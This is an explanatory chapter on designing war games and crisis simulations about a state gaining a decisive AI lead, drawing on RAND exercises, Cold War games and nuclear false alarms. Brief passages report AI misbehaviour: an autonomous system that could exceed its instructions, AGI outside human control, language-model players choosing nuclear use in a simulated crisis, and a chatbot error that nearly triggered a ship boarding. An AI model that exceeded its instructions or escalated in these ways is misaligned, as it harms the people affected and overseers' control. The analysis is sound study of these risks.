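# War games and crisis simulation for AI competition between states

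## What a war game about an AI lead is

A war game is an exercise in which people make decisions for opposing sides, and those decisions affect the situation they face next. The modern form began in Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote instructions for playing out tactical manoeuvres. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), most armed forces used war games of some kind for training and planning over the next two centuries. Political scientists now use them too, because games let them study rare events that leave little evidence (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, 2022). A crisis in which one state seems about to gain a decisive lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is such an event.

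A typical game on this subject uses a scenario that RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation, calls Two Moonshots. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes it. Ten to sixteen people play the senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor opens the meeting. The intelligence agencies report that China's leaders have decided to spend US$200 billion on reaching artificial general intelligence within twelve months. The group questions an expert about the report, considers whether the date is believable, and works out what to advise the President. The game then skips ahead to a time when a leading American company claims that its own system has reached artificial general intelligence, and the company wants direct help from the government.

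### What the game simulates

The game simulates a meeting in which a few senior people with partial information and little time must advise the President. It contains no working AI system and no model of combat. Nobody plays the Chinese leadership, whose decisions the organisers wrote beforehand. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a companion report under the same main title, describes the usual format. A session lasts two hours and requires no preparation. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players are to assume that the world is otherwise much like today's. Each player represents the interests and responsibilities of a post without imitating anyone who has held it.

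Rich Girven of RAND, who counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios in about a year, says the purpose of such a game is to help a government prepare by finding out which decisions, capabilities and plans it might need. The game does not forecast what will happen. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, a war game can show that a course of events is plausible but not that it is probable, and people can easily draw a false lesson from a single play.

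In 1905, according to the same British handbook, Major General Grierson ran a five-month game of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the British Army across the Channel in seven days, but in the game the crossing took 34 because too few transports were available. Anyone who doubted that result could check it by counting the available transports. The capabilities of an AI that nobody has built can't be checked this way, so the designer has to assume them, and players' decisions are partly a response to those assumptions.

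### The vocabulary of gaming

The intelligence report and the company's claim in the scene are both *injects*, pieces of information that the organisers give to players during play. A *turn* is one round of information, discussion and decision, and it represents a stated span of time in the scenario. The meeting about China's programme is the first turn and the meeting about the company's claim is the second. In other games, a turn can represent anything from a few minutes to several years. A *run* is one complete play with one set of players, so if a second group worked through the same two meetings, that would be a second run. People choose differently even from identical starting points, so organisers hold several runs when they can.

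The *control team* runs the game, knows what is true in it and plays every role not assigned to a player. In the scene, the team is the facilitator, the expert who gives the briefings, the staff who take notes and whoever wrote China's part. They have to keep the game focused on its question and the story coherent while leaving the players free to decide, and these duties can conflict. If the group in the scene wanted to telephone Beijing, a member of the control team would have to answer as a Chinese official or explain why nobody was answering.

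*Adjudication* means deciding what the players' moves bring about. Suppose that the group recommends a cyberattack on a Chinese data centre and the President agrees. Somebody now has to determine whether the attack works, whether China notices and what China does about it. The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes four methods:

- free adjudication, in which umpires use their professional judgement;
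- rigid adjudication, in which rules and data fixed in advance give the answer;
- semi-rigid adjudication, in which the rules give an answer that an umpire may change or overrule;
- consensual adjudication, in which players and umpires settle the outcome together.

Rigid methods work best where good data exist, as they do for the range of a gun. There are no good data for AGI, so even a precise-looking table of outcomes would contain somebody's guesses. Games about an AI lead therefore rely heavily on judgement, and the ministry's warning that adjudicators can become the "dominant player" is especially relevant to them. If the adjudicators privately believe that AGI will arrive overnight, it will soon do so in the game.

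NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* lists three essentials of a war game: players who make decisions, friction that makes those decisions hard, and consequences to which the players must respond. Friction can come from a live opponent, scripted injects, scarce resources, or incomplete or contradictory information. A *tabletop exercise* is a guided discussion of an unfolding scenario, often with one side played by people and the rest scripted. The scene above is a tabletop exercise. Both turns were written before play began, so the company's claim arrives regardless of what the group advised about China an hour earlier. DEWH, a British defence wargaming hub, places such exercises on a spectrum from facilitated discussion to fully adversarial war game. To make the scene more adversarial, the organisers would have a second group play the Chinese leadership in another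 room, pass each side's decisions to the other through the control team, and write the second turn only after the first had ended.

That version would also be a *crisis simulation*, which is a war game about decisions under threat of war, usually made by political leaders, with little or no modelling of combat. Many such games end without any fighting, so the word "war" can mislead. Names also vary. RAND calls its sessions both exercises and games, and military organisers often label the sides by colour, with blue for friendly forces and red for the opponent. To judge what kind of evidence a game offers, it is more useful to know who made the decisions, who opposed them and what followed from them than what the game is called.

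It used to be obvious that the players in a war game were people. NATO Allied Command Transformation requires human players and classes an exercise in which an automated system makes the decisions as simulation-assisted analysis. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues, in a definition that Tecott quotes in her review of their article, say a war game has human players, a scenario, rules, and outcomes that carry consequences. Researchers have since begun to use language models, AI systems that produce text, as players. By both definitions, a game with no human player is not a war game, even if its transcript looks like one.

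### AGI and three technical terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Smith and colleagues describe two approaches to defining it, one based on whether a system can perform every intellectual task at human level or better, and the other focused on how rapidly it could go on to reach superhuman levels. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, which reports on games played up to May 2026, still calls AGI hypothetical. If players are told "China will have AGI in a year", one who has the first definition in mind may picture a very large supply of cheap skilled labour that would strengthen China over some years. Another, thinking of the second, may picture a system that within weeks outclasses every human strategist and hacker. The two will disagree about how urgent the news is, and may not notice that they are using different definitions.

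A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. *Computing power* is the processing capacity needed to train and run such systems. It comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres, which makes it the most physical part of the contest and an obvious target for export controls or sabotage. *Model weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that encode the model's abilities. They are stored in computer files, so a spy who copies the files has the model and needs only the software and enough computing power to run it.

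### What a decisive lead would mean

A *decisive AI lead* is an advantage in AI so large and lasting that a rival could no longer resist or catch up. An AI that could break into a rival's military networks faster than defenders could repair them would give a state a large advantage, but that advantage would achieve little if the rival had an equal system three weeks later. By contrast, a company could stay slightly ahead of its foreign competitors for a decade without giving its government any power to coerce other states. Predd and colleagues use a related term, "durable first-mover advantage", for what officials would have to assess. Whether any AI lead could be decisive is disputed.

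People can fear such a lead without settling the dispute. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes two teams that each expect immense power and riches from arriving first, and are each afraid to think what the other would do with the same strength. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) addresses the military concern that an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled capabilities could lead to aggression and escalation. The race is also dangerous for the leader. A RAND study that models it mathematically lists the dangers as an AGI outside human control, misuse by non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, and instability between great powers that ends in conflict. In that model, the incentives keep favouring speed until the competitors find a way to coordinate based on a shared knowledge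 of the risks.

A government that expects its rival to pull decisively ahead has a reason to act early, because it expects all its options to work less well later. *Preventive action* is sabotage, cyberattack or force used to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. The rival can follow the same reasoning and may decide to hide its progress or speed it up. This can happen even if neither side wants a war. A *false alarm*, a warning of an attack or breakthrough that is not under way, could set off the same sequence. The games try to put players in this situation.

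### Three difficulties

Nuclear weapons gave earlier designers a rival's growing strength, doubtful intelligence and the fear of surprise. AI makes three parts of that problem harder.

**Speed of gain.** A missile force grows one missile at a time. Each missile needs materials, a factory, a launcher and a crew, so a rival usually has years to notice the growth and respond. A trained AI system can be running on thousands of machines soon after its developers finish it, if they have the computing power, and it may help them build its successor. The rate at which capability grows is therefore one of the most consequential settings the designer chooses. If a measured capability doubles every six months, a state one year behind has a quarter of the leader's level. With a *doubling time* of three months, the same delay leaves it with a sixteenth. Neither fraction translates directly into military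 power, so the designer also has to decide how capability affects military power in the game.

**Neither side can verify the other's progress.** Satellites can photograph missile silos, and test flights are hard to conceal. A satellite photograph of a data centre does not show which model is running inside or how capable it is, and the same chips can serve ordinary customers at one time and train a frontier model at another. In the opening scene, officials face two claims they cannot quickly check: a foreign government's implied timetable and a domestic company's account of its own product. A state that has stopped its programme would find that equally hard to prove. Inspectors cannot confirm that software is absent by counting it, as they can with missiles, and opening the state's systems to a rival might give away the technology the rival lacks.

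**Uncertain attribution.** *Attribution* means establishing who or what caused an attack, and whether anyone intended it. A ballistic missile has a launch point and a path that radar can trace, although missile warning has had its own failures. A cyberattacker can work through machines in other countries and leave clues that point to someone else. With AI, it is also possible that nobody ordered the attack. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argues that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under an intruder's control, and that the country under attack might struggle to tell an accident from a rival's decision. US and Chinese experts whose proposals appear in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* say that Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to judge in some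 cases. In one scenario in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a Chinese influence campaign exploits real domestic anger about AI and job losses before physical attacks on AI infrastructure begin, so players have to separate protest from foreign action.

### What the designer has to settle

The designer of a game about these difficulties can start with the crisis games and the record of false warnings from the nuclear age. The designer then chooses a question, a form of game that can answer it, and people fit to play it. Next, the designer decides what a lead gives its holder, how fast it grows and how much of a rival's progress each side can see, and writes an incident in which the players cannot be sure who was responsible. The players also need ways to stop, slow down or reassure the rival, so that escalation is not their only move. Language models can fill some or all of the seats, which makes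 many more runs practical but changes what the runs are evidence of. After play, the organisers have to work out which decisions came from the players' judgement and which from the scenario they were given. Games already played need the same scrutiny, as does the question of how much a government should rely on them.

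## What to take from nuclear crisis games and warning failures

By autumn 1949 both the United States and the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons, but nobody had fought a war in which both sides could use them. Strategists could study Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but Japan had no nuclear weapons to strike back with, so the bombings couldn't show them whether, for example, a small nuclear strike would stay small. Olaf Helmer, a mathematician at RAND, told colleagues that war-gaming was a substitute for experiment, because nobody could drop bombs on armies and factories to see what would happen. His remark is in the archives that Emery (2021) used to reconstruct RAND's first crisis games in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*. Officials who worry about a decisive AI lead are in a similar position to those early strategists.

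### Two Cold War Games at RAND

In the mid-1950s, RAND's mathematicians and social scientists built separate games, both called the Cold War Game. The mathematicians hoped to test real strategies. Their players jointly ran nineteen countries with simple five-commodity economies, and could trade, form alliances, sabotage one another and go to war. A fixed table gave the effects of a hydrogen bomb. For example, a first strike on an undamaged country destroyed 50 per cent of its capital and 30 per cent of both its population and its forces. Helmer wanted experts to put their judgement into the rules and exercise none during play. He compared the human player to an analogue computer that takes in stimuli and produces decisions.

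Herbert Goldhamer, Hans Speier and their colleagues in the social science division thought that culture, psychology and emotion mattered too much in politics for such rules to work. In their game, specialists played the governments of the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe, and could try anything a referee found feasible. They submitted their moves in secret, and the referees could pass on a whole move, leak part of it or mislead the other side about it. A committee called Nature added events that no government controls, such as a famine, the death of a leader or a technical development. A game about AI could use such a committee, because a breakthrough may surprise even the government of the country where it happens.

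The social scientists played their game four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two plays took a few days each and were mainly for working out the design. The third took four weeks, with a dozen RAND staff giving it about half their time. For the fourth, thirteen people, including three senior officers from the State Department, spent nearly all of April 1956 on it. The Soviet and European teams had to act as they thought their governments would, while the American team could try any strategy it liked.

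In one play of the mathematicians' game, the United States and the Soviet Union began by using hydrogen bombs, and a third player, representing an invented Middle East, then occupied both. The last round of that game also ended in atomic war. In the social scientists' game, by contrast, nobody used a nuclear weapon. W. P. Davison of RAND recalled that its players felt a "crushing responsibility", and that people who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised.

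Emery attributes this restraint to the game's realism, which he thinks engaged the players' emotions and, through them, their moral judgement. He may be right, but the comparison can't establish it, because the two games differed in their players, rules, secrecy and length, and RAND played each only a few times. Emery also concedes that the records don't show why the mathematicians' players went nuclear so readily. The contrast does show how much can depend on a game's design, since two groups in the same building gamed the same rivalry in the same years and only one kept getting nuclear war. A finding that players attacked a rival's AI programme is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the organisers built the game.

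Goldhamer wrote in 1954 that he was not trying to build a quick and effective test of Cold War strategies. In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, Goldhamer and Speier (1959) claimed somewhat more, recommending political gaming for teaching, for finding problems that needed research, and for trying out a strategy before real events tested it.

The method spread through people who had played it. Davison took leave from RAND to teach at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he directed a political game. Lincoln Bloomfield, a political scientist there who had worked at the State Department, then ran one about the collapse of the Polish government. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied threats and bargaining, designed crisis games for the Kennedy administration. He argued for gaming because nobody, however clever, can list the things that would never occur to them. A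 live opponent can think of some of them. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, repeats a remark that John McNaughton, a Pentagon aide, made during the Cuban missile crisis: "this crisis sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". The endorsement is useful because McNaughton had experienced both, but it concerns how the games felt and is little evidence of whether they predicted anyone's choices.

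### SIGMA: senior players and an unwelcome answer

The best-known games of the 1960s concerned Vietnam. The Joint War Games Agency, a Pentagon office, ran the SIGMA series between 1962 and 1967. According to the archive's description of the agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*, three teams of about fifteen people from the government, the military and the intelligence agencies played from 6 to 9 April 1964. The game used free adjudication and was meant to test American strategies for an escalating conflict in Vietnam.

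The White House took part in the SIGMA games. In his *Letter from McGeorge Bundy to Maxwell D. Taylor* (1964), Bundy, the National Security Advisor, accepted an invitation to SIGMA I-64 and named Michael Forrestal of his staff for one of the teams. Most players in that game were working-level officials. The players in SIGMA II-64, later the same year, included Bundy himself, the director of the CIA, and Generals Earle Wheeler and Curtis LeMay. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* covers a further game, held in the last week of July 1965, whose players ranged from lieutenant colonels to major generals, with civilians of similar rank.

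War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports the series' findings that the United States could not win by bombing alone, fight and win a limited war, or control how the conflict escalated. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University that holds many of the records, adds that the games pointed to a long and costly war with severe political effects at home. It also claims that the games accurately predicted the dates on which the United States would start bombing and land Marines at Da Nang.

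The bombing campaign began in March 1965 anyway. In *The US Decision To Go Big*, a CIA study of the period, Ford concluded that policymakers ignored intelligence judgements and game outcomes that did not support their enthusiasm for bombing the North. They were already moving the government towards bombing because they believed nothing else could stop morale collapsing in South Vietnam. The Hoover Institution likewise finds little evidence that the games influenced policy. Bundy and the generals had been present at the game, so a lack of first-hand exposure can't explain why it changed so little.

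A CIA officer complained after SIGMA I-64 that many players had assumed that attacks on North Vietnam would weaken the war effort in the South and make Hanoi call off the Viet Cong, so someone who held that view could have left the game still believing it. The accurate dates also prove less than they seem to, because some of the people in these games worked on the real contingency plans, and the scenarios may have followed the plans' timetable. For a game about AI, the practical lesson is to ask the sponsors before play which result would make them change course. If they can't name one, the game may still train its players, but it probably won't affect the decision.

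### Proud Prophet

Proud Prophet, a war game the Pentagon ran in June 1983, used actual American war plans. Most of what the public knows about it comes from Paul Bracken, a strategist who took part and described it in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). According to Bracken, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, secretly made the top American decisions. The players tried ideas then current in Washington, including firing a few nuclear weapons to show resolve, in the hope that Soviet leaders would accept a ceasefire. The Soviet team treated the strikes as an attack on the country and responded with a much larger one. By Bracken's account, half a billion people died in the game's first exchanges.

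Bracken credits the game with a large effect on policy. He says it discredited limited nuclear war among the officials who had played, and that the administration's language became more careful. The Pentagon has released its report on the game only with heavy deletions, so the claim of influence rests largely on one participant's memory. The change also had other causes. President Reagan had said publicly in April 1982, more than a year before the game, that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. The game may well have strengthened a view its sponsors were already coming to hold, whereas SIGMA contradicted its sponsors' views.

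The American team meant a small strike as a message, but the Soviet team took it as the start of a war. A rival could misread a "limited" cyberattack on a data centre in the same way. A game designer can discover this only by letting the people playing the rival decide what the attack means. If the control team scripts the rival's response, it has already decided how well the rival understands the signal.

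### How often senior players used nuclear weapons

Proud Prophet was unusual in ending this way. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) studied the records of 26 American political-military games held between 1958 and 1972, including SIGMA I-64. The players, who included diplomats, officers and civilian strategists, used nuclear weapons in only two games.

Pauly sorted the players' explanations by type. Ludvik counts twelve games in which players feared retaliation and escalation, nine in which they said nuclear weapons would serve no useful military purpose, eight in which they worried about their country's reputation, and one in which they feared setting a precedent. Moral objections were also rare, appearing in either two or three games (Ludvik's review gives both numbers). Even in the DETEX exercise, whose designers had tried to make small nuclear weapons attractive and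 low in risk, there was no sign that the American team thought bombing would deter further attack.

There are good reasons for caution about these figures:

- The players knew that nobody would die. Many became absorbed all the same: Emery reports that 64.9 per cent of 77 participants in the MIT games described their emotional involvement as "extreme" or "intense".
- Restraint is only surprising if the situation tempted players to use nuclear weapons, and Pauly gives little detail about most scenarios. Ludvik points out that the description of one game, POLEX I, consists of the words "Poland crisis". NATO stayed out of real crises in Hungary and Czechoslovakia without anyone needing a theory of nuclear restraint.
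- Ludvik considers about a quarter of the coding decisions debatable. In one passage the players both doubted that nuclear weapons had any role and feared escalation, but Pauly counted only the fear.
- Several motives often appear together. Fear of retaliation was the only one in five games and military uselessness in one, so the records can't show that concern for reputation would have been enough by itself.

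The study also found that senior players were more reluctant than undergraduates who had played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s. This is a reason to be careful with AI games that use students in place of officials. Researchers have since run experimental nuclear games to test such differences more directly.

It would be a mistake to expect the same restraint in a crisis over AI. Pauly's players held back from using nuclear weapons, an act everyone at the table would recognise. They knew roughly what it would do to a city and expected a nuclear-armed enemy to retaliate. Stealing model weights or disabling a power supply crosses no line that clear, and a player may see either as the cautious option. The records don't show how often the same people would have approved deniable sabotage.

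### Three alarms from the nuclear age

Emery notes that RAND's social scientists did not consider a nuclear accident, or a launch based on a mistake about the other side, in their Cold War Game. This was an important omission, and events soon showed that these risks were real.

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for an attack on North America, showed a large Soviet missile strike. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. Duty officers called a conference to assess the threat. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, about ten fighters took off, and the President's airborne command post took off without him. Meanwhile, officers directly checked the satellites and radars that should have detected the missiles. None had detected anything,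 and within minutes the officers judged the alarm false.

The usual explanation is that someone had loaded a training tape into the live system. Official accounts refer more cautiously to test data that entered it by mistake. In either case, the display was convincing because the data had been written to look like a real attack. In June 1980, by contrast, a faulty computer chip produced missile counts that kept changing, and duty officers could see that they made little sense. A designer who wants a believable false alarm about AI should therefore make it coherent, like a competent intelligence report about a real breakthrough. The designer should also either give players some way to discover the mistake or deliberately decide not to.

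Within days of the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter to complain of the danger. NORAD moved the kind of testing that had caused the alarm to a separate facility.

The Soviet alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner, killing everyone on board. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the centre near Moscow that received data from a new satellite warning system. The system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he distrusted the new equipment and did not expect anyone to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Ground radar, which could detect missiles only later in their flight, picked up nothing. Investigators eventually blamed sunlight reflecting from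 high clouds.

Petrov made the right judgement under great strain, but we can't be sure that he saved the world, as many accounts say. He had no authority to launch anything, the officers above him would also have waited for word from the radars, and we don't know what they would have done if he had reported an attack. His reasoning depended on knowing what a real attack should look like. An analyst who receives a report that China has reached AGI can't reason this way, because nobody knows what the first signs would be. The radars also provided an independent check on the satellites. Game designers should ask what the equivalent would be for a report about AI, and should not invent one merely because players need it. Lacking such a check is worse when the event is rare, because even a good detector may then produce mostly false alarms.

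### The dispute over Able Archer 83

Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83. From 7 to 11 November 1983, headquarters staff in Western Europe practised the procedures for requesting and releasing nuclear weapons. Since 1981, Soviet intelligence had been running a programme to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. During the exercise, Soviet commanders placed some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of unusual activity but advised against raising the American alert.

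Historians and intelligence officers still disagree about how dangerous this was. American intelligence analysts concluded in a May 1984 estimate that Soviet leaders had not believed war to be imminent. But in 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews intelligence for the White House, reported that the United States might have unknowingly put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". That report was declassified in 2015. The historian Simon Miles argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet intelligence knew the event was only an exercise because it had watched earlier ones, and that records from the former Warsaw Pact show no expectation of an attack.

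The main dispute is over what the aircraft alert meant. Commanders would have armed their aircraft if they expected an attack, but also if they thought one unlikely and wanted to be safe. The alert is well documented, but there is little evidence of what Soviet leaders believed, which is needed to show that they came close to ordering a strike. The more alarming accounts therefore claim more than the evidence supports, though it is also hard to prove that there was no danger.

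The dispute is useful to game designers because it shows how hard it is to judge a rival's motives. Even with decades of hindsight and many documents, experts can't agree whether one side's precautions came from fear or routine, and players in a crisis over AI will have only hours. If a rival suddenly disconnects its data centres from the internet, players should have to consider that it may be preparing an attack, protecting itself from one or repairing a fault. In a game with two live teams, the organisers can ask each team afterwards what it intended and compare the answer with what the other team believed.

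### A Chinese ship and a chatbot

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes a recent case in which AI was part of the warning process. According to the article, an intelligence report circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces began planning to intercept the ship.

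Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* relays CNN's account. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, supplied information about the ship's manifest, and a special operations analyst used a chatbot to examine it. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which officials treated as ordinary intelligence. Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board and that military aircraft were in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, learned that AI had helped to produce it, and found the error.

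CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". It could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool. Neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii answered its request for comment. Other articles, including The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), attribute the story to CNN, so they do not independently confirm it.

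Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction, and that people preoccupied with rogue AI have neglected a danger that arose under direct human supervision. The complaint about neglect has some merit, but the extinction claim skips many steps. American troops would have had to board, China would have had to respond with force, and leaders on both sides would have had to keep escalating until one of them used nuclear weapons. A boarding would plausibly have caused a serious crisis, and a game could explore how that crisis might develop.

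The mistake became more persuasive as it moved through the system. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that the second use of AI put the findings into the format that military decision-makers are used to trusting. NORAD's officers could check the individual sensors in 1979, but the recipients of the ship report had a finished document and apparently did not know at first how the analyst had made it.

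An organiser can easily reproduce this situation. The control team gives players a polished report about a rival's AI programme and prepares a second page on where each claim came from. Players receive the second page only if they ask for it, and waiting for it uses up some of the time they have left to decide. Note-takers record whether anyone asked and what the group had already ordered by then. This tests whether players ask where claims came from, a habit officials will need whether or not a decisive AI lead is possible.

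### Nuclear and AI competition compared

Nuclear history is most useful to the game designer where it concerns people who must act on incomplete information, and less useful where a result depended on the physical properties of nuclear weapons. The most important example of such a dependence is *assured retaliation*, a country's ability to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker, for instance with missiles on submarines that the attacker can't find. Fear of retaliation explains much of the restraint in Pauly's games, but having the second-best AI gives a state no comparable ability to punish the state with the best AI.

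A state that falls behind in AI may still have its nuclear weapons, however. If its submarines remain hidden and its missiles still work, the state ahead in AI can't safely coerce it beyond a certain point, and the lead is less decisive than it looked. If AI could find the submarines or disable the command system, the comparison with nuclear crises would fail where players rely on it most. Unless the scenario specifies whether AI can do this, players will make different assumptions about who can threaten whom. The designer therefore has to decide before play, even if the players remain uncertain.

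A nuclear explosion also leaves no doubt that someone has used a nuclear weapon, whereas attacks through computers have no such clear moment. In *Strategic Information Warfare*, Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) concluded from a 1995 exercise for RAND that the United States might not know when an attack was under way, who was attacking or how. The exercise used "The Day After", a format earlier applied to nuclear proliferation, and did not involve advanced AI.

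The table sets out which parts of the nuclear experience a designer can reuse.

| Feature of nuclear competition | Does it carry over to AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of moving second | Yes | A nuclear state feared losing its weapons before it could fire them. A state behind in AI may fear that sabotage, force or bargaining will soon stop working. |
| Pressure of time | Yes, on a different scale | Leaders may have to act before they can check a warning. A missile alarm leaves minutes, while a race in AI may leave months and a cyberattack within it only minutes. |
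| Signalling | Yes, but signals are harder to read | Rivals still draw conclusions from alerts, exercises and pauses. They misread visible military moves, and much of what happens in AI development is invisible to them. |
| Hotlines | Yes, with limits | A direct line lets leaders explain an accident or deny an order, whatever the weapon. It can't prove that the caller is telling the truth. |
| Countable weapons | No | Each warhead is a separate object that someone must build. Anyone with the files can copy a model, and the number of copies says little about what it can do. |
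| Satellite observation | Mostly no | Satellites can see a data centre's buildings and power supply, but they can't see the capability of the software inside. |
| Assured retaliation | No | A weaker AI does not guarantee that its owner can punish an attack. Existing nuclear forces may still do so, if the leader's AI can't disable them. |
| A clear moment of use | No | A nuclear explosion is unmistakable. A state may use AI for months in research, spying or sabotage before its rival notices, and the two may disagree about which act was the attack. |

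## Choosing the question, the form of game and the players

Suppose a defence ministry asks for "a war game about an AI race with China". The organiser can't sensibly pick a format or invite anyone until the ministry says what it wants from the game. It may want to find problems its staff have overlooked, such as who has the authority to disconnect a private data centre. It may want to compare policies, such as whether a crisis goes better with or without a hotline for AI incidents. It may want to test a causal claim, for example that having less time to decide makes leaders more likely to approve sabotage. Or it may just want its officials to practise.

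One game can rarely serve to find overlooked problems, run an experiment and train people. Players looking for overlooked problems need the freedom to depart from the organiser's plan. In a test of whether short deadlines cause sabotage, that freedom gets in the way, because a group that departs from the plan faces a different situation from the others, and the organiser can't tell whether the deadline or the new situation changed its decision. In training, an instructor may stop play to point out a mistake, which would spoil an experiment.

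### Matching the form to the purpose

A short guided tabletop suits the search for overlooked problems because it is easy enough to repeat with many kinds of expert. It also suits training. The *Secure Tomorrow Series Scenario Workshop Facilitator Guide* (2023), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes a workshop that takes seven hours and a staff of seven, three of whom only keep records. The main weakness of a guided tabletop is that nobody is trying to defeat the players' plan.

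In a two-sided free game, live teams oppose each other and may try anything the umpires consider feasible. RAND's social scientists chose this form in the 1950s. It can reveal problems that arise only between the sides, such as when one side pauses AI development and the other suspects a trick. But each play takes its own course, so it is hard to tell whether a different policy would have changed the outcome.

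To compare policies, the organiser needs to keep more of the game the same between runs. A rules-based game with several teams allows this, because the organiser can change one policy and play again under the same rules. *Nuclear Games*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, used four iterations, each with a different set of defences, to examine whether missile defence makes a region with several nuclear powers less stable. Its designers wanted more than two players because a third makes coalitions possible, so a finding from a two-player game may not hold. Coalitions matter in AI competition too, because a country that makes advanced chips could strengthen whichever side it joins. Intelligence Rising, in which teams direct rival states and companies, also has several sides. Playing through a single policy is not enough to compare it with others. RAND (2018) noted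 that war games about military command usually have players act out one prescribed structure, without rigorously comparing it with the alternatives.

A causal claim needs a controlled experiment, in which many groups face the same crisis except for one feature that the organiser varies. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, argue that most games described as analytic fall short of this because they have few runs, the players' backgrounds and moods differ, as do the adjudicators, and games bias people towards action in a way that real life does not.

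League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, also give an example of how easily a designer can create a result. They had language models play two nuclear-armed states in a border crisis. The states avoided war, and did so again when one of them had extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the designers instead told that state to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. Because they ran each version only a few times, League and Dawson don't claim to have found the cause, but the result is still a good reason to be careful with the players' instructions. A team whose role card tells it to "win the AI race" may behave aggressively because of that sentence, and the organiser may then report the aggression as a finding about AI.

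A formal model has no players. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) works out mathematically which strategies work best for competitors in a race to AGI. Designers can use such a model before a game to check whether the assumed rewards already make attacking first the best move. If they do, the game will mostly test whether the players notice this.

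The typical analytical game for the US government costs from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, according to *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Organisers seldom publish what their games cost, so the table below gives relative costs. The lengths and numbers of runs are rough guides.

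| Form | Cost | Length of a run | Players | Practical number of runs | What the organiser can infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short guided tabletop | Low | Two hours to a day | About 10 to 20, all on one side | Four to ten per scenario | Which questions, gaps and disagreements come up |
| Two-sided free game | High, mainly in people's time | A day to several weeks | Two or more teams, plus umpires | One to four | Which sequences of move and countermove are plausible |
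| Rules-based game with several teams | Moderate to high, with much of it spent on design | Half a day to a few days | Three or more teams | A handful to several dozen | Which policy does better if the rules are right |
| Controlled experiment | Low per run, high in total | An hour or two | Many small groups | Dozens or more | Whether one change altered these players' decisions in this scenario |
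| Formal model | Low | No play, but weeks or months of analysis | None | Unlimited recalculation | What follows from the assumed goals and rewards |

### How the Day After method works

RAND's Day After AGI exercises, which include Two Moonshots, are guided tabletops, a method more than thirty years old. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) used it in *"The Day After..." Study* to examine the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. The US Air Force sponsored the study, which was meant to survey how the people who support Washington's policymakers thought about the problem.

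The researchers first considered several other methods. A literature review would have covered only the few people who publish. Interviews would have taken too long. They had no way to draw a random sample for a questionnaire, and they worried that percentages would look more precise than they were. They also considered a game with one group playing the United States and another playing a new nuclear power. They rejected it because separate games might differ too much to compare the players' strategies, and running the games would distract the researchers from watching them.

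In the game run by Millot and colleagues, groups of six to 12 people acted as advisers to the President. They began on "the day of" a critical change in who had nuclear weapons and moved on to "the day after" someone had used one. Then they went back months or years to "the day before", to consider which policies might have prevented the crisis or reduced its harm. At each step the group wrote the President a memo. Across four scenarios, 239 people took part at least once, including military officers, congressional staff, defence consultants and journalists. Millot and colleagues said the findings had no statistical standing, but they believed they had found the main schools of thought in Washington.

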